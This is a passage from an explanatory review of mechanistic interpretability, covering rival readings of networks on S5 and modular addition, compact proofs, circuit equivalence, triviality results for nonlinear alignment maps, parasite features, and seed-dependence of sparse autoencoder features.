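where n₉₍ᵢ₎ is the number of the arrow to which g moves arrow i, and S is the sum of the differences between all pairs of numbers. Suppose the numbers are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so that S is 20. The right answer scores 5, because g moves nothing. If g swaps the arrows numbered 1 and 2, one of them moves up by 1 and the score is 3.75. Any shuffle that moves one arrow to a lower number must move another to a higher one, so every wrong answer scores less than 5.

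The earlier accounts are compatible at the level of single neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have the arrow structure exactly when they come from one representation and are constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other, so each group had found something true that the other's account didn't predict. The accounts did contradict each other about whether the networks multiply matrices. Both were also incomplete, because the matrix account didn't explain how ReLU could carry out the multiplication, and the coset account allowed many choices of weights, including some that would solve the task badly.

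The arrows also explain why networks learn one representation of S5 much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The matrix account left this unexplained. The more common representation needs only five arrows and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs ten arrows and 100 neurons.

### Proving accuracy from a reading

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by using them to prove that a network is accurate. Running the network on all 14,400 inputs measures its accuracy exactly, but requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less computation, in what researchers call a *compact proof*.

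They began with an idealised network that follows the account exactly. Under the arrow account, this network treats all inputs alike, so a single forward pass shows whether it is always right and by what margin. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. If the ideal network scores the right answer 10 points above any other and the discrepancy can't exceed 6, the real network must also be right. If the discrepancy could be 12, the proof gives no guarantee for that input. A mistaken account can't lead to a false guarantee, because the calculation includes every difference between the real network and the ideal one.

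Proofs based on the arrow account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S5. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to run every input. With the coset account, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for all 100 networks, although their actual accuracy was 100%. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

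The arrow account also guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. On inspection, 45 of the 100 departed from it. Some didn't use the same numbers for the arrows throughout, and others had no neurons for some pairs. These networks still gave the right answers, and the researchers could only speculate about how some of them did it. All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier groups had noticed, so even together those properties don't determine how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

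A poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an account. The coset account rested on true observations but still gave a guarantee of 0%, possibly because some assumptions used to turn it into a proof were too pessimistic. Interventions, by contrast, can seem to support a false account. When Wu and colleagues repeated the coset experiments on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction as before. A strong guarantee is better support, but it doesn't show that an account is the only one, since a relabelled version would give the same guarantee.

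### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition, the kind used on a clock, has caused a similar dispute. Neel Nanda and colleagues had concluded that networks add this way by placing both numbers on a circle and adding their angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) called this the clock algorithm and reported that similar networks often used another, the pizza algorithm. Some networks switched sharply between the two when the researchers changed the networks' width or how strongly they used attention.

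In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points. If their angles are A and B, the average lies on the line through the centre at angle (A + B)/2, at a distance of |cos((A − B)/2)| from the centre. For 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour clock, the angles are 240 and 180 degrees, so the average lies at 210 degrees, 0.87 of the way to the edge. For 1 and 1, it lies on the edge at 30 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and their averages lie on one straight line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza. The clock algorithm adds the angles instead, which puts both pairs at 60 degrees on the edge.

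The readings therefore make different predictions about the same activations. In a clock, the point is always the same distance from the centre, whereas in a pizza it gets closer to the centre as the two numbers move apart on the circle. When the numbers are nearly opposite each other, the point in a pizza gives little information about their sum.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a range of answers that lie close together once the numbers are arranged around a circle in a suitable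 order. Different neurons use different orders, and the right answer is the one that all the ranges share. The theory implies that the number of orders a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks matched this.

McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to a search procedure that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue. On this view, the two differ only in their details. But programs that follow the same general procedure can still work differently inside, so we can't tell from the shared algorithm which details are right for a particular network.

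*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), by several of the same researchers, goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues took a trained clock network and a trained pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined the inputs to groups of neurons in the first layer after attention. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. Activations in both were also strongest when the two numbers were close together, which researchers had treated as a sign of the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. In a network that kept the two inputs separate instead of adding them, the points formed a doughnut shape in four dimensions.

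If this is right, the clock and pizza readings were rivals, and the clock reading was wrong about this part of the network. Both readings are compatible with the general algorithm, so the algorithm couldn't have revealed the mistake.

### When different circuits do the same job

It is harder to tell whether two circuits in a language model are rivals, because nobody has a formula for what either computes. Two studies from 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions.

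*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies a copying task in which the model should predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and searched for circuits in five models of the Pythia family. They ran three searches in each model for each band and for a control group of mixed words, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 37% of their connections on average, and circuits from repeated searches within the same band shared only 39%. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for rare and common words.

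Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one band. When the researchers added these to the connections that all the conditions shared, accuracy on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the band the added connections came from. The researchers also swapped activations in the full models between inputs from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the input that supplied the activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both inputs came from the same band.

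To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to answer either by copying from the prompt or by using a memorised table, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two methods. In these models, the connections specific to one method did not help with the other.

Mahale replied to this study using the thousands of GPT-2 circuits produced by varying the search settings. Interchangeable circuits should tend to be right and wrong about the same sentences. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but two circuits that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Mahale corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, and got 0.015.

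Part of the explanation is that many of these circuits were tiny and no better than guessing. That can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including sizes at which the circuits were right about 95% of the time. In the four larger models in the Pythia study, the circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Unrelated errors would produce about the same agreement, roughly 79% to 92%, because those circuits were right about 88% to 96% of the time. The transfer tests and the swaps in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are stronger evidence.

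Another difference is that the Pythia study changed the words and kept the same search method, while Mahale changed the method. Unrelated errors also don't prove that circuits carry out different computations. Two photocopies of one recipe, smudged in different places, will mislead cooks about different steps. Mahale's circuits could likewise be damaged copies of one mechanism, though they still wouldn't be interchangeable for someone who needs to predict which sentences the model gets right.

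They are also not interchangeable for someone who has to report how the model works. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement for a regulator, such as that the behaviour depends mainly on a few components in late layers. A pair of circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, only reduced this to 59.4%. Mahale studied one model and one task, so the figures may differ for others.

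### Comparing readings by the networks that fit them

Sun and Toneva propose a formal definition of when two interpretations are equivalent. An *implementation* of an interpretation is a network that the interpretation correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

This is stricter than requiring both interpretations to fit the same network. The XOR network fits both the OR reading and the AND reading. But another XOR network has just two hidden units, one for "the first input but not the second" and one for "the second but not the first". It fits the OR reading but not the AND reading, because the AND reading has to distinguish no true inputs from two and these hidden units don't. The readings are therefore not equivalent, even though no swap on the original network separates them.

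The definition also applies to readings with different amounts of detail. Some networks sort by swapping neighbours and others sort in other ways, so the networks that implement the detailed reading, "sorts by swapping neighbours", are a subset of those that implement the general one, "sorts". If two readings differ only in their labels, and the rules for matching networks to readings allow the relabelling, the same networks implement both.

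Real interpretations are approximate, so Sun and Toneva define a distance between them. They fix an architecture and a class Π of permitted alignment maps. For an interpretation A, they write Π⁻¹(A) for the set of implementations that match A under some map in Π, with output errors below a chosen limit. They measure how far apart two implementations are by comparing their internal values on the same inputs. The distance between interpretations A₁ and A₂ is then

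d(A₁, A₂) = d_H(Π⁻¹(A₁), Π⁻¹(A₂)),

where d_H is the *Hausdorff distance*. To find it, take each member of either set, measure the distance to the nearest member of the other set, and keep the largest result. For the sets of numbers {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}, the distance is 2, because 5 is 2 away from 3 and no other number is further from its nearest match. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if the distance is below some threshold ε.

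Sun and Toneva also measure the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, which they call *interpretive compression*. An interpretation that is a complete copy of the circuit, with only one permitted map, has one implementation and no compression. An interpretation like "the network somehow produces its output" has a huge range of implementations, so it gives little information about any of them.

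Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. They make variants of a network by changing components that don't contribute to the behaviour, which should leave its interpretation the same. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to its variants' activations than to a second network's. If the two networks share an interpretation, neither the variants nor the second network should be consistently closer. They can compute the resulting score, *congruity*, which runs from 0 to 1, without knowing either network's interpretation.

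They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. Congruity was high between networks with the same program, averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task with John and Mary, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

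The method measures similarity by how well a linear function maps one network's activations to the other's, so it may miss nonlinear relationships. The definition depends on which maps Π contains. If Π contains only one map, two relabelled versions of a circuit may count as different. If it contains every possible map, then under mild assumptions almost any network counts as an implementation of almost any interpretation, and the definition no longer distinguishes rivals from relabellings.

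## Why the permitted translations must be restricted

If researchers may use any alignment map, the claim that a network implements an algorithm becomes *trivial*, meaning it would be true of any network. Philosophers discovered this problem long before anyone tried to find algorithms in trained networks.

### A rock that runs a traffic light

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every *finite automaton*, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. A simple traffic light, for example, has three states and goes from green to amber to red and back to green. Suppose someone reads the temperature of a rock once a minute as it warms in the sun.

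| Minute | Temperature (°C) | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | green | red |
| 2 | 15.1 | amber | amber |
| 3 | 15.2 | red | green |
| 4 | 15.3 | green | red |
| 5 | 15.4 | amber | amber |
| 6 | 15.5 | red | green |

The first translation defines "green" as "15.0 or 15.3 degrees", and the other colours in the same way. Under this translation, the rock goes through the states of a traffic light in the right order, while under the second it goes through them in reverse. Such translations can be constructed as long as the rock is never in exactly the same state twice, which Putnam thought was true of anything exposed to its surroundings. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that the construction depends on relabelling the states after the fact.

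David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an automaton's rule also covers what *would* happen in other circumstances. A traffic light with a pedestrian button would respond in a definite way if someone pressed it, even if nobody does. The table has no entry for what the rock would have done if a cloud had cooled it to 14.7 degrees. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) adds that computers are useful only because they are reliable in this counterfactual sense.

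But Chalmers himself showed that anyone free to define states with "or" can translate the unrealised histories too. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which keeps running whatever else happens, and a dial that someone sets at the start and then leaves alone. Each combination of dial setting and clock time is a different physical state, so a translation can give it whatever label the automaton's rule requires. The rock then has the right counterfactuals for any automaton without inputs.

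Chalmers therefore proposed a stricter requirement, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. In his proposal, a machine's state has several parts. To implement the machine, an object must have a separate component for each part, and the components must affect one another as the parts do. Interpretability researchers test something close to this when they swap the values of individual variables.

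### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman had made a similar point in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. For example, someone might claim that some relation puts Ann, Ben and Cleo in order. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation, including the set of (Ann, Ben), (Ben, Cleo) and (Ann, Cleo). That set exists whatever the three people are like, and a similar one exists for any three objects, so we learn from the claim only that there are at least three things.

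"Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cleo" is much more informative because it names the relation, but it is no longer a claim about structure alone. Someone who says that a network has the structure of an algorithm under *some* alignment map faces the same problem as Russell, and has to specify which maps are allowed.

### A false reading that passes every swap

Interventions don't solve this, as the first AND network shows, even though a swap is a much stronger test than a rock's temperature at 9 a.m. Suppose an algorithm first checks whether its two inputs match, stores the result as v, and answers True if v and the first input are both true. It computes AND correctly, because the first input is true and matches the second only when both are true. Nothing in the network's two weighted sums looks like a comparison of the inputs.

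We can still make the network fit this algorithm by numbering its four hidden states 1 to 4, for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The alignment map writes each number twice, so that state 3 becomes (3, 3). The first copy serves as v, with 1 and 4 meaning that the inputs match.

With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, swapping the first copy gives (1, 3). In the algorithm, the same swap makes v true while the first input is still true, so the answer is True. No ordinary run produces the pair (1, 3), so we can translate it back into any activations not already assigned to another pair. If we choose h₁ = h₂ = 0.6, the output is 0.2 and the network's answer is True. There are twelve such mixed pairs, and the algorithm's answer is True for three and False for nine. We can give each pair its own activations that produce the right answer, which makes the score on these swaps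 100%.

Sutter and colleagues proved that this is possible in general. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. Text meets this condition.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it, without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a place of its own, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
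5. The network does the task correctly.

If all five conditions hold, then every algorithm that solves the task has a reversible alignment map under which the network and the algorithm agree on every swap of values taken from real inputs.

The proof extends the trick with the doubled numbers. If the inputs form a list, so do the states they produce at a given layer. There are more real numbers than any list can contain, so a map can give every state a different number in every coordinate. Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, and with it the value of any variable in the algorithm. A swap creates a combination of numbers that belongs to no ordinary state. By the third assumption, some activations produce the answer the algorithm gives for that combination. Slightly different activations produce it too, so the map can always assign unused activations to each combination. The proof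 repeats this for each layer in turn.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second almost certainly holds for transformers, the networks behind most language models, if their weights are random and we ignore rounding. They also checked 1.28 million inputs in a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail in models with very large vocabularies, though this seems rare.

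As Geiger and colleagues point out, this is a stronger triviality result than Putnam's, because it holds even under the requirements that philosophers added in reply to him. The map also prevents a reading from locating a variable in any particular place, since every coordinate carries all the information about the input. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that agreement under interventions doesn't show where a variable is represented.

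### Networks that have learned nothing

A theorem that a map exists doesn't show whether anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried maps of increasing complexity. The simplest left the activations unchanged, so each variable had to occupy its own set of units. The next were rotations, which they call linear maps. The most complex were themselves neural networks, built so that their steps could be reversed.

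One experiment used a small network that receives four short lists of numbers. It outputs "true" if the first two lists and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs, and "false" otherwise. The algorithm under test checks whether each pair is equal, stores both results, and then compares them. With linear maps, the scores for the trained network dropped at the third layer, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence about where the network stores the two results. With the complex maps, the scores were nearly perfect at every layer, so there was no such drop.

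The researchers then tried an untrained network with random weights. The most complex map still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on a task with only two possible answers.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first list into a variable. Every map scored about 50% on it. When the researchers cut the map's training data from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map scored over 99% on those 1,000. It was probably too small to memorise what the theorem's construction requires for the full set.

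The next experiment used the task with John and Mary, and language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. Untrained models of every size aligned with the algorithm perfectly. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, less accurately than before training.

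A model that can't find the right name gives it after a swap because the map has learned to move the model's state to one that produces that name. Much of the ability to do the task is therefore in the map. A basic check is to run a swap with the same input as base and source. This changes nothing, so it would expose these models by leaving their own wrong answers in place. It wouldn't detect a false interpretation of a model that does the task well.

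The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with its accuracy, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% throughout, even before training. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned some of the task themselves.

In the most informative experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm each network would use. Let P, Q and R each be true when a certain pair of inputs is equal. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer, but computing them produces different intermediate results. Using swaps, the researchers trained some networks to use the first formula and others to use the second. In the networks trained on the first formula, at the layer where it was trained in, linear maps scored about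 100% for the first formula and 75% for the second. In the networks trained on the second, they scored about 100% for the second and 65% for the first. The nonlinear maps fitted both formulas almost equally well in both kinds of network.

### Testing a map on new inputs

The theorem's map is an extreme case of *overfitting*, which means fitting the data at hand in a way that fails on new data. It has a separate entry for every combination of states, and the proof doesn't imply that a map trained on some inputs will work on others. One natural response is to accept a reading only if its map also works on inputs that weren't used to find it.

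In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment with John and Mary, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When they used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did reasonably well. So the untrained model's perfect scores seem to have depended on particular names.

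But the untrained model had already passed a test on new sentences, and a researcher who stopped there would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Researchers therefore have to decide which kinds of novelty matter. The networks with a known formula are a harder case, because the test inputs were fresh random numbers and the nonlinear maps for the wrong formula worked on those too. Since the theorem covers all possible inputs, every false reading that meets its assumptions has a map that works on every one. Testing on new inputs is still worthwhile because it makes researchers less likely to find such a map by chance.

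Geiger and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever any map connects the two, since the map lets people control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every such claim *explains* much. If we say that a child judges whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation by comparing the pictures in each pair and then comparing the results, we expect her to succeed with arrows as well as faces. A good explanation of a network should support similar predictions. Geiger and colleagues cite research by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps to find variables in language models. Those variables helped predict whether a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices restated in Turkish lira.

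Control seems a weak test, though. In the AND example, we made the network answer True by overwriting the hidden units with 0.6 and 0.6, and we could have done that without mentioning whether the inputs match. If Geiger and colleagues are right, the word "implements" carries little information, and the dispute becomes which implementations explain anything.

### Keeping the maps linear

Most researchers allow only linear maps. One reason is that each layer of a network usually begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so anything that lies along a direction in activation space is immediately available to the next step. Neuroscientists use a similar rule of thumb about what one brain area can easily read from another.

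Requiring the map to be linear makes readings easier to refute. For example, it rules out the algorithm that checks whether the inputs match. With a linear map, the effect of a swap on the hidden units depends only on the difference between the source state and the base state. Going from (1, 0) to (0, 0) changes the hidden units by −0.45 and −0.05, and so does going from (1, 1) to (0, 1), so the two swaps must change the output by the same amount. No linear map can therefore match the algorithm, because the first swap would have to raise the output from −0.50 to above zero and the second would have to lower it from 0.05 to zero or less.

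But networks may not store everything linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found what they called onion representations. The direction of a state gave the symbol and its size gave the position in the sequence, so a single line held the same symbol's entries for several positions. Geiger and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had found a variable stored nonlinearly in a large pretrained language model. That is some evidence for linearity, but most of the searches they describe assumed linearity and would have missed a nonlinear variable.

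Linear maps can also find variables that the model doesn't use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model with one extra unit, g, which is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another quantity, n, decides the verb, which is "are" if n is above zero and "is" otherwise. The state (g, n) is (−1, −1) for a sentence about one man and (1, −1) for a sentence about one woman.

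A reversible linear map can replace the coordinates g and n with g and n − g. The man's sentence then has the coordinates (−1, 0) and the woman's has (1, −2). Swapping the first coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (1, 0), which translates back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the model now outputs "are". A researcher could conclude that the model makes verbs plural for women, although g is connected to nothing and the model has never done this on a normal run.

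This resembles the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, except that n needn't be dormant, since the model uses it in every sentence. *Parasite Features* proves that linear maps can create such a link whenever one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the states are far enough apart. A stricter version of the proof covers rotations. *Parasite Features* also reports a trained map that made the choice between "is" and "are" in a real Pythia model depend on the subject's gender.

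Nobody would believe that reading, but people had taken their second case seriously. To add 27 and 64, you carry a one, because 7 and 4 make 11. A benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that language models store a variable for the carry. If Llama 3.1 8B does, replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable. A slightly more flexible linear map succeeded, but the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The researchers could also use the carry information to shift answers by amounts other than 10, whereas a real carry should shift them only by 10.

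Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Language models can compensate for missing parts, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model ignores these dimensions. But the small drop and the right angle together make the carry reading hard to believe. The two directions were not at right angles for a feature that the model does use, whether a verb's subject is singular or plural.

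### Penalties for complicated maps

Researchers could penalize nonlinear maps instead of banning them, an approach they tried with probes some years earlier. A powerful enough probe can learn a property from raw information about the words, so its success may reflect the probe's own learning more than the network's representations. A very simple probe may miss information that the network uses.

As one remedy, John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested in 2019 giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels is probably good at memorising. Others, including Tiago Pimentel, plotted accuracy against complexity and reported the whole curve. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov counted the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already had the activations. This count includes the bits needed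 to describe the probe and to correct its errors, so it penalises both complexity and inaccuracy.

Sutter and colleagues, who include Pimentel, say that this debate was never resolved and that alignment maps have revived it. To see why, suppose a linear map scores 90% and has complexity 1 on some scale, while a nonlinear map scores 100% and has complexity 8. If we subtract one percentage point for each unit of complexity, the nonlinear map scores higher, 92 to 89. If we subtract two, the linear map scores higher, 88 to 84. The choice of map therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which the network's behaviour doesn't determine. Voita and Titov's method avoids choosing a penalty by measuring everything in bits, but the number of bits depends on the language used to describe the probe.

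Comparing maps can be informative even without a limit on how complicated a map may be. In the Pythia model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly even before training, while one- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only as training advanced. Training therefore made the algorithm easier to fit with simple maps. This doesn't establish that the model uses the algorithm, because some other algorithm might have become easier to fit as well.

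### Whether the simplest reading is the right one

Linearity and penalties both rest on the idea that simpler readings deserve more belief. This idea gives us strong reason to reject the theorem's maps. A table with an entry for every pair of sentences would be too large for any computer to store, so a rotation is clearly preferable.

Nelson Goodman's word "grue" shows a problem with the idea. A thing is grue if someone first examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are grue", because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But suppose some people grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which has the same definition with blue and green swapped. They would define "green" as "grue if first examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition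 of "green" would be the one that mentions a date.

Interpretations of networks have the same weakness. Suppose a state passes every test for tracking whether a statement is true. It also passes every test for tracking whether a statement is "trelieved", meaning that it is either in the test set and true, or outside the test set and widely believed. A researcher can refute this rival by testing more statements, but someone can then redefine "trelieved" using the larger test set. We reject such rivals because their definitions are contrived, but that judgment depends on already having a vocabulary in which they look contrived. Goodman's answer was to prefer words that have served people well in past predictions.

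The choice of programming language has a limited effect on how simple a reading is. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the reading, changing the language can alter that length by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages. If the translators take up to 1,000 bits, the change could easily reverse the ranking of two readings of 300 and 340 bits, but it could not make a reading of several billion bits simpler than either. Simplicity can therefore rule out the most contrived maps in any reasonable language, but it is unreliable for choosing between two readings that a researcher might actually propose.

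A network's own operations, weighted sums and the nonlinear steps between them, suggest which translations to permit. This basis is less arbitrary than most and is probably the best defence of linear maps. It isn't conclusive, because information that the next layer can't use may be easy to use three layers later.

Simplicity can also favour the wrong answer. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this for preferences in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split a person's behaviour into a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, so that the behaviour is p(R). Suppose Tom eats cake whenever someone offers it. He may love cake and do what he likes best, hate it and always do what he likes least, or want nothing and follow the rule "eat cake when offered".

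All three accounts predict the same behaviour, and each takes only a few more symbols to write down than the behaviour itself. No account can be much shorter, because any account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. So these three are about as simple as possible. The truth may be that Tom would rather be healthy and is weak-willed around cake. That account is likely to be longer, since it has to specify which part of the behaviour comes from desire and which from weakness.

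A reading of a network also has two parts, an algorithm and an alignment map, and complexity can move from one to the other. Someone could treat the whole network as the "algorithm" and use a map that changes nothing, which gives a perfect score but no insight. Or they could choose a very short algorithm and put the rest of the complexity into the map. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns behaviour, and researchers who can swap activations have more evidence than that. But the result still shows that minimising total length may not put the boundary between the parts in the right place, so researchers have to justify a separate limit on each part.

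### The case for good explanations

Explanatory virtues such as simplicity and breadth may still be more than a matter of taste. For trained networks, there is a reply to Newton-Smith's complaint that simplicity only makes a theory more likeable. Geiger and colleagues point to evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn in ways that compress what they have seen. In some small networks, a method that works on new cases gradually replaces memorised answers during training. If training favours compact solutions, then a compact reading is more likely to be right, regardless of what researchers prefer. Norton treats simplicity as a stand-in for facts about the case, and here the fact would be how the network came about.

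How much a reading explains matters too. The arrow account of the networks that combine shuffles also explained which representations they learn most often, and it led to compact proofs. A contrived map explains only the swaps it was built to pass. Simple readings are also easier to refute, because they have fewer parts that a researcher can adjust after a failed prediction.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop this view by treating explanation as a kind of compression. They say people understand data when they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce it or predict more of it. They add that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also want explanations to be *faithful*, meaning that the explanation's intermediate states closely match the network's activations at each layer. This demand is sensible, but it can't replace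 a restriction on the permitted translations. If the explanation's states are "match" and "no match" and the network's are 0.45 and 0.05, we have to choose a translation before we can tell whether they agree.

The argument from training also has a gap. A network that does well on new inputs probably has some compact structure in terms of its own operations, but that structure may not be compact in terms that people find natural. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the assumption that it is, which they call a conjecture. They think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this assumption is true.

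## Whether activations divide into features in only one way

Before researchers can say what a part of a network does, they have to divide the network into parts. The reading "h₁ stores the first input" treats single units as the parts, which didn't work for the rotated AND network. Single units are often a poor choice in large networks too, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the *superposition hypothesis*, is that a network represents more features than it has units by storing them as overlapping directions in activation space. If so, researchers have to find the right directions before they can say what any of them represents.

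### One state in several bases

Suppose a layer has two units, and four inputs put it in the states (2, 1), (4, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 4). A *basis* for this two-dimensional space is a pair of directions that we can combine to produce any state. The table gives the amount of each direction needed to produce these four states in three bases.

| State | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
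|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| (4, 2) | 4 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| (2, 4) | 2 and 4 | 3 and −1 | 0 and 2 |

All three descriptions are exact, as are infinitely many others. But only the basis in the last column describes every state with a single non-zero number, because the four states lie on two lines through (0, 0) and no other pair of lines contains all four. So if we require *sparsity*, meaning few non-zero numbers per state, we get one basis, apart from the order and length of its directions. If the states were scattered across the plane, no basis would be sparse, and the requirement wouldn't single one out.

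Sparsity can also favour the wrong description. Suppose the network uses (2, 1) for "blue" and (1, 2) for "square", so that a blue square gives (3, 3). Describing that state takes both features, but adding a third direction, (1, 1), makes it possible to describe it with one. The sparser description then has a "blue square" feature that the network doesn't. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but using nine, one for each combination, is sparser because each coloured shape then needs one feature instead of two.

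### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Sparse autoencoders search for such directions automatically. An encoder turns a state x into a long list of feature activations z₁, …, zₘ, most of them zero, by taking a weighted sum for each feature and applying ReLU. A decoder then multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a reconstruction x̂. The list of directions is called a *dictionary*. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise the average, over many states, of

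loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the squared distance between the state and its reconstruction. The second, the *L1 penalty*, is lower when the activations are small or zero, and λ sets its weight. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. For the blue square, the penalty is 4.47λ with separate "blue" and "square" directions and 4.24λ with a single "blue square" direction, so it favours the composite feature.

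Many newer autoencoders, called TopK autoencoders, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each state. Both kinds start training from random weights, and a number called the *seed* determines which ones.

### Autoencoders that differ only in their seed

If activations divide into features in only one way, a good method should find the same features whatever its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the features of two dictionaries to maximize their average *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder directions gave the same pairing, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. This threshold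 allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart.

Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Those with 32,768 features trained on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one dictionary. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of just 0.10.

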